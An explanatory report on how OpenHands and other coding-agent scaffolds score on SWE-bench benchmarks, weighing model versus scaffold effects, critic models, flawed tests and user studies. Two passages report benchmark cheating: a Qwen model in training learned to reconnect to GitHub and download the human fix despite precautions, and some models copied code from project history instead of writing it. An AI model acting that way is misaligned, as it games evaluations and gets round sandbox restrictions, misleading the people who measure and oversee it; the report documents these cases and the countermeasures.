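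Aider could use GPT-4o, which came out in May, two months after Cognition's test, so its result can't show that its software was better than Devin's. But by 2 June 2024, less than twelve weeks after Devin's launch, an openly available agent had beaten Devin's published score on the same tasks. OpenDevin probably passed Devin's score too by 23 July, when its 26.0% on Lite came within one task of Aider's result.

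## OpenHands scores since August 2024 and what drove them

OpenHands resolved 53% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in November 2024 and 79.0% in a test published in March 2026. Most of that gain came from better language models. The scaffold still affects the score, but the size of its effect depends on the model.

### From 27% to 79%

In autumn 2024 the company moved its test sandboxes to the cloud, where it could run 32 tasks at once, cutting a full run of SWE-bench Lite from two days to several hours. Neubig and Wang, in *Evaluation of LLMs as Coding Agents on SWE-Bench (at 30x Speed!)*, used the new system to test ten models with the same default agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, resolving 27% of Lite at about $0.30 an issue. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than the older GPT-4o and sometimes kept configuring the environment when it could have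 finished. The strongest open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V2.5, beat some of the closed ones, and DeepSeek cost 0.3 cents an issue. Using the same agent throughout makes this a fair test of the models, except that the company had developed the agent mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which may have favoured them.

CodeAct 2.1, released on 1 November 2024, scored 41.7% on Lite and 53% on Verified. Neubig and Wang had changed both the scaffold and the model, but results from Moatless Tools, another open scaffold, help to separate the two effects. In a leaderboard snapshot reproduced by Yu and colleagues, Moatless rose from 26.7% to 38.3% on Lite when it switched to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands rose from 26.7% to 41.7% with the same change of model. If the new Claude helped both equally, it accounts for about 12 of OpenHands' 15 points. This estimate is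 rough because the Moatless developers may have improved their software too.

On 17 April 2025, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reported 60.6% on Verified with one attempt per task, and 66.4% with a critic model choosing among five attempts. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists three other OpenHands entries from the public leaderboard. The earliest, from February 2025, is labelled "4x scaled", which suggests four attempts per task. The 79.0% score comes from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for which Alibaba's Qwen team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands as a comparison for its own model. OpenDevin's two creators belonged to the Qwen team in 2024.

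| Date | Model | Test set | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | 27% |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Lite | 41.7% |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Verified | 53.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude, probably four attempts | Verified | 60.8% |
| April 2025 | not given, one attempt | Verified | 60.6% |
| April 2025 | not given, five attempts and a critic | Verified | 66.4% |
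| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 70.4% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 77.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, run by the Qwen team | Verified | 79.0% |

### How a critic model raises the score

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so an agent that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. The difficulty is choosing which patch to submit without access to the hidden tests. Aider's automatic checks had let many wrong patches through. OpenHands trained a second model to choose:

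1. The agent attempts the task five times, starting afresh each time.
2. The critic model reads the record of each attempt and gives it a score, which predicts whether the patch will pass.
3. The software submits the patch with the highest score, and the hidden tests run only on that patch.

Wang's team built the critic from Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on recorded attempts whose patches they had checked with unit tests. The last step of an attempt received a value of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed. Each earlier step received 0.99 times the value of the step after it:

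r_t = 0.99 × r_{t+1}

A step taken 50 steps before a successful finish is therefore worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, while every step of a failed attempt is worth 0. The critic learned to predict these values. Wang suggested that the critic could eventually guide the agent during a run, since it can score unfinished attempts.

The rise from 60.6% to 66.4% is 29 more tasks out of 500. It took 2,000 additional agent runs, or about 69 for each extra task resolved, plus the computing for the critic. Wang doesn't give the cost, but at the $0.30 per issue that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost on Lite, the additional runs would come to about $600, or roughly $20 per extra task. The returns also diminish. Wang describes the improvement as log-linear, so each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount, in this case 2.5 points.

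About five weeks after Wang's post, OpenHands passed the critic's result with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4, scoring 70.4%. The entry's label doesn't mention repeated attempts.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Yin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 in seven scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite. SE-Agent, which revises its approach over three rounds, resolved 54% of the tasks, SWE-agent 53%, Trae 51% and OpenHands 49%. The other three resolved 10% or less because they lacked tools for producing a patch in the correct format. OpenHands resolved 13 fewer tasks than SWE-agent, which may be partly because Yin and colleagues adapted their prompts from SWE-agent's. OpenHands cost about $54 for the 300 tasks, compared with $42 for SWE-agent and $16 for Trae.

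The Qwen team compared three scaffolds on Verified, allowing up to 300 turns per task. One was mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down program from SWE-agent's developers that gives the model a command line but no special tools for searching or editing files. The dash means the team could not get reliable results for that combination.

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
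| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

With Claude Opus 4.5, the best and worst of the three scaffolds differed by only six tasks out of 500, or 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of a single score at this level is nearly two points, so the difference is too small to rank the scaffolds. The choice mattered much more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resolved 38 more tasks in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent. The best scaffold also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best in OpenHands, while GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 did best in SWE-agent.

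Small gaps between scaffolds also deserve caution because published scores for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 vary by more than many of those gaps. The scores range from 68.0% in the company's SDK paper to 70.4% on the leaderboard and 72.8% in *Confucius Code Agent* (2025). Different software versions could explain the variation, as could the amount of reasoning allowed, which *Confucius Code Agent* found to affect Claude's results.

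The same paper offers evidence that scaffolds matter. Its scaffold resolved 74.6% of Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, while mini-SWE-agent resolved 70.6% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, mini-SWE-agent had scored 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. Replacing the scaffold therefore added 9.7 points and replacing the model added 5.7, so at least in 2025, a good scaffold could improve scores more than a new model release.

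### Why a minimal scaffold comes close

When mini-SWE-agent is described as a 100-line agent, the figure refers only to its central loop. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole program at about 9,000 lines of Python. Its design is still far simpler than that of OpenHands, and the survey's figures suggest that its score disadvantage has shrunk with each generation of Claude.

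| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Anthropic's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | – | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

Mini-SWE-agent trailed Anthropic's scaffold by 10.9 points with the oldest model and by 4.1 with the newest. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse without SWE-agent's editing command. Recent models can do the same work with ordinary shell commands, probably because developers now train them on long recordings of agents at work.

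The scores also give a fairly clean measure of progress in the models. Claude's score in mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% with 3.7 Sonnet to 82.0% with Opus 4.7, and little of that gain came from the scaffold. SWE-bench now shows mini-SWE-agent results by default on its Verified leaderboard so visitors can compare models under the same conditions.

Scaffolds make a bigger difference on harder tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks than Verified, the Qwen team measured 46.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in SWE-agent and 32.4% in mini-SWE-agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was only 1.4 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, OpenHands scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Opus 4.5 and 8.1 points higher with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The near-tie on Verified therefore reflects both a strong model and a fairly easy test.

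Some of the differences may come from how well a model follows a scaffold's command format, since a model that could fix a bug will still fail if the scaffold can't parse its commands. The Qwen team tested ten models on the formats of five coding tools. GPT-5.2 produced correct commands 84% of the time in one format and 14% in another, and GLM-4.7 ranged from 100% to 0% across the formats.

By October 2026 little had changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer models in mini-SWE-agent and two other scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5. Inkling scored lowest in Pi, not in the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

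### Wrong patches and leaked answers

All these scores rely on tests that wrong patches sometimes pass. To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the human developers' fixes. When a patch and a fix behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were too weak. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch passed it but crashed when only x had gaps.

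The team also fixed the harness's test-result parser, which had misread test names that ran over two lines. In total, they found 176 wrong patches that had passed on Lite and 169 on Verified. Correcting the scores changed 18 of 44 rankings on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified.

Many agents had almost equal scores, so small corrections changed their rankings. OpenHands lost three tasks on Lite, which lowered its score from 41.7% to 40.7%, and six on Verified, which lowered its score from 53.0% to 51.8%. It stayed third on both lists. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has apparently solved.

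Agents can also look up the answer. While training its model, the Qwen team took precautions similar to those in Cognition's test of Devin. But as the model improved, it learned to reconnect the project to GitHub and download the human-written fix. The team then blocked any command that contained both a GitHub address and a file-download program, and found no more cheating when it inspected the runs by hand.

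### Benchmarks after Verified

By May 2026 the highest score on Verified was 93.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to laboratory-reported figures collected in AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says*. That leaves little room to distinguish the leading models, particularly since some of the remaining tasks have faulty tests. When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on Pro are also approaching the maximum, ranging from 84.1% to 97.7% on its revised version in the October test of three scaffolds.

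OpenHands has responded with an index that covers more kinds of work. It still uses SWE-bench Verified for fixing issues but adds four other areas (Neubig, 2026). Three of these are building software from scratch, measured by Commit0, writing tests, measured by SWT-Bench, and working on visual interfaces, measured by SWE-bench Multimodal (OpenHands, 2026). The fourth is gathering information.

Three months after the index began, OpenHands ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first overall, with GPT-5.5 close behind. Many models did well at fixing Python issues, but Claude and GPT models stood out at building software from scratch. Some models had copied code from a project's history in the building test instead of writing it, and several scores fell by 10 to 30 points after OpenHands prevented this.

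The newer comparisons don't show how OpenHands now compares with Devin. Yin and colleagues tested only publicly available scaffolds, and the Qwen team didn't include Devin either. Cognition has meanwhile developed the FrontierCode benchmark, which is one of three tests in the coding-agent index described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

### People working with OpenHands

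In benchmarks, the agent works alone, but most users give it further instructions and check what it has done. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to program for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students used Copilot regularly and had never used an agent. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

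The students solved 60% of their tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. For correct solutions, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot, but the OpenHands total was 27.9 minutes including the agent's working time. 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, and they tended to prefer Copilot for future work. Some complained that the agent did more than they had asked. The sample was small, and three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands.

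Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied a much larger group of 15,000 people using OpenHands for their own work, over 36,000 sessions. The software randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. Users could rate the work from one to five stars, but they rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5%. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded code. They then used the real ratings to correct for systematic errors in the predictions.

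Changing the model had the largest effects. Satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's task list raised satisfaction by 3.1%. Summarising long conversations earlier saved money without a measurable loss in satisfaction. This agrees with the benchmark evidence that models matter more than scaffolds, but both scaffold changes were modest, and the study didn't compare OpenHands with a different scaffold.

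The ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude for four of the seven matching kinds of work. The largest gap was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0% on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in the ratings. Some categories had as few as 35 ratings, so the individual figures are uncertain.

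### Training models in OpenHands

Developers have also used OpenHands to help train models other than Devstral. The Qwen team used it as one of six scaffolds for generating training data. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which describes a large collection of practice tasks for coding agents, used OpenHands to test models trained on those tasks. Its 32-billion-parameter model resolved 59.8% of Verified in OpenHands and 62.4% in SWE-agent, and its 72-billion-parameter model resolved 65.0% and 66.0%.

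The Qwen team found that training in one scaffold carried over only partly to others. Training on recordings from SWE-agent helped a model moderately in OpenHands, but training on recordings from OpenHands did little for it in SWE-agent. A model's score in a scaffold therefore depends partly on whether its developers trained it there, so comparing scaffolds with the same model can still favour the one used in training.
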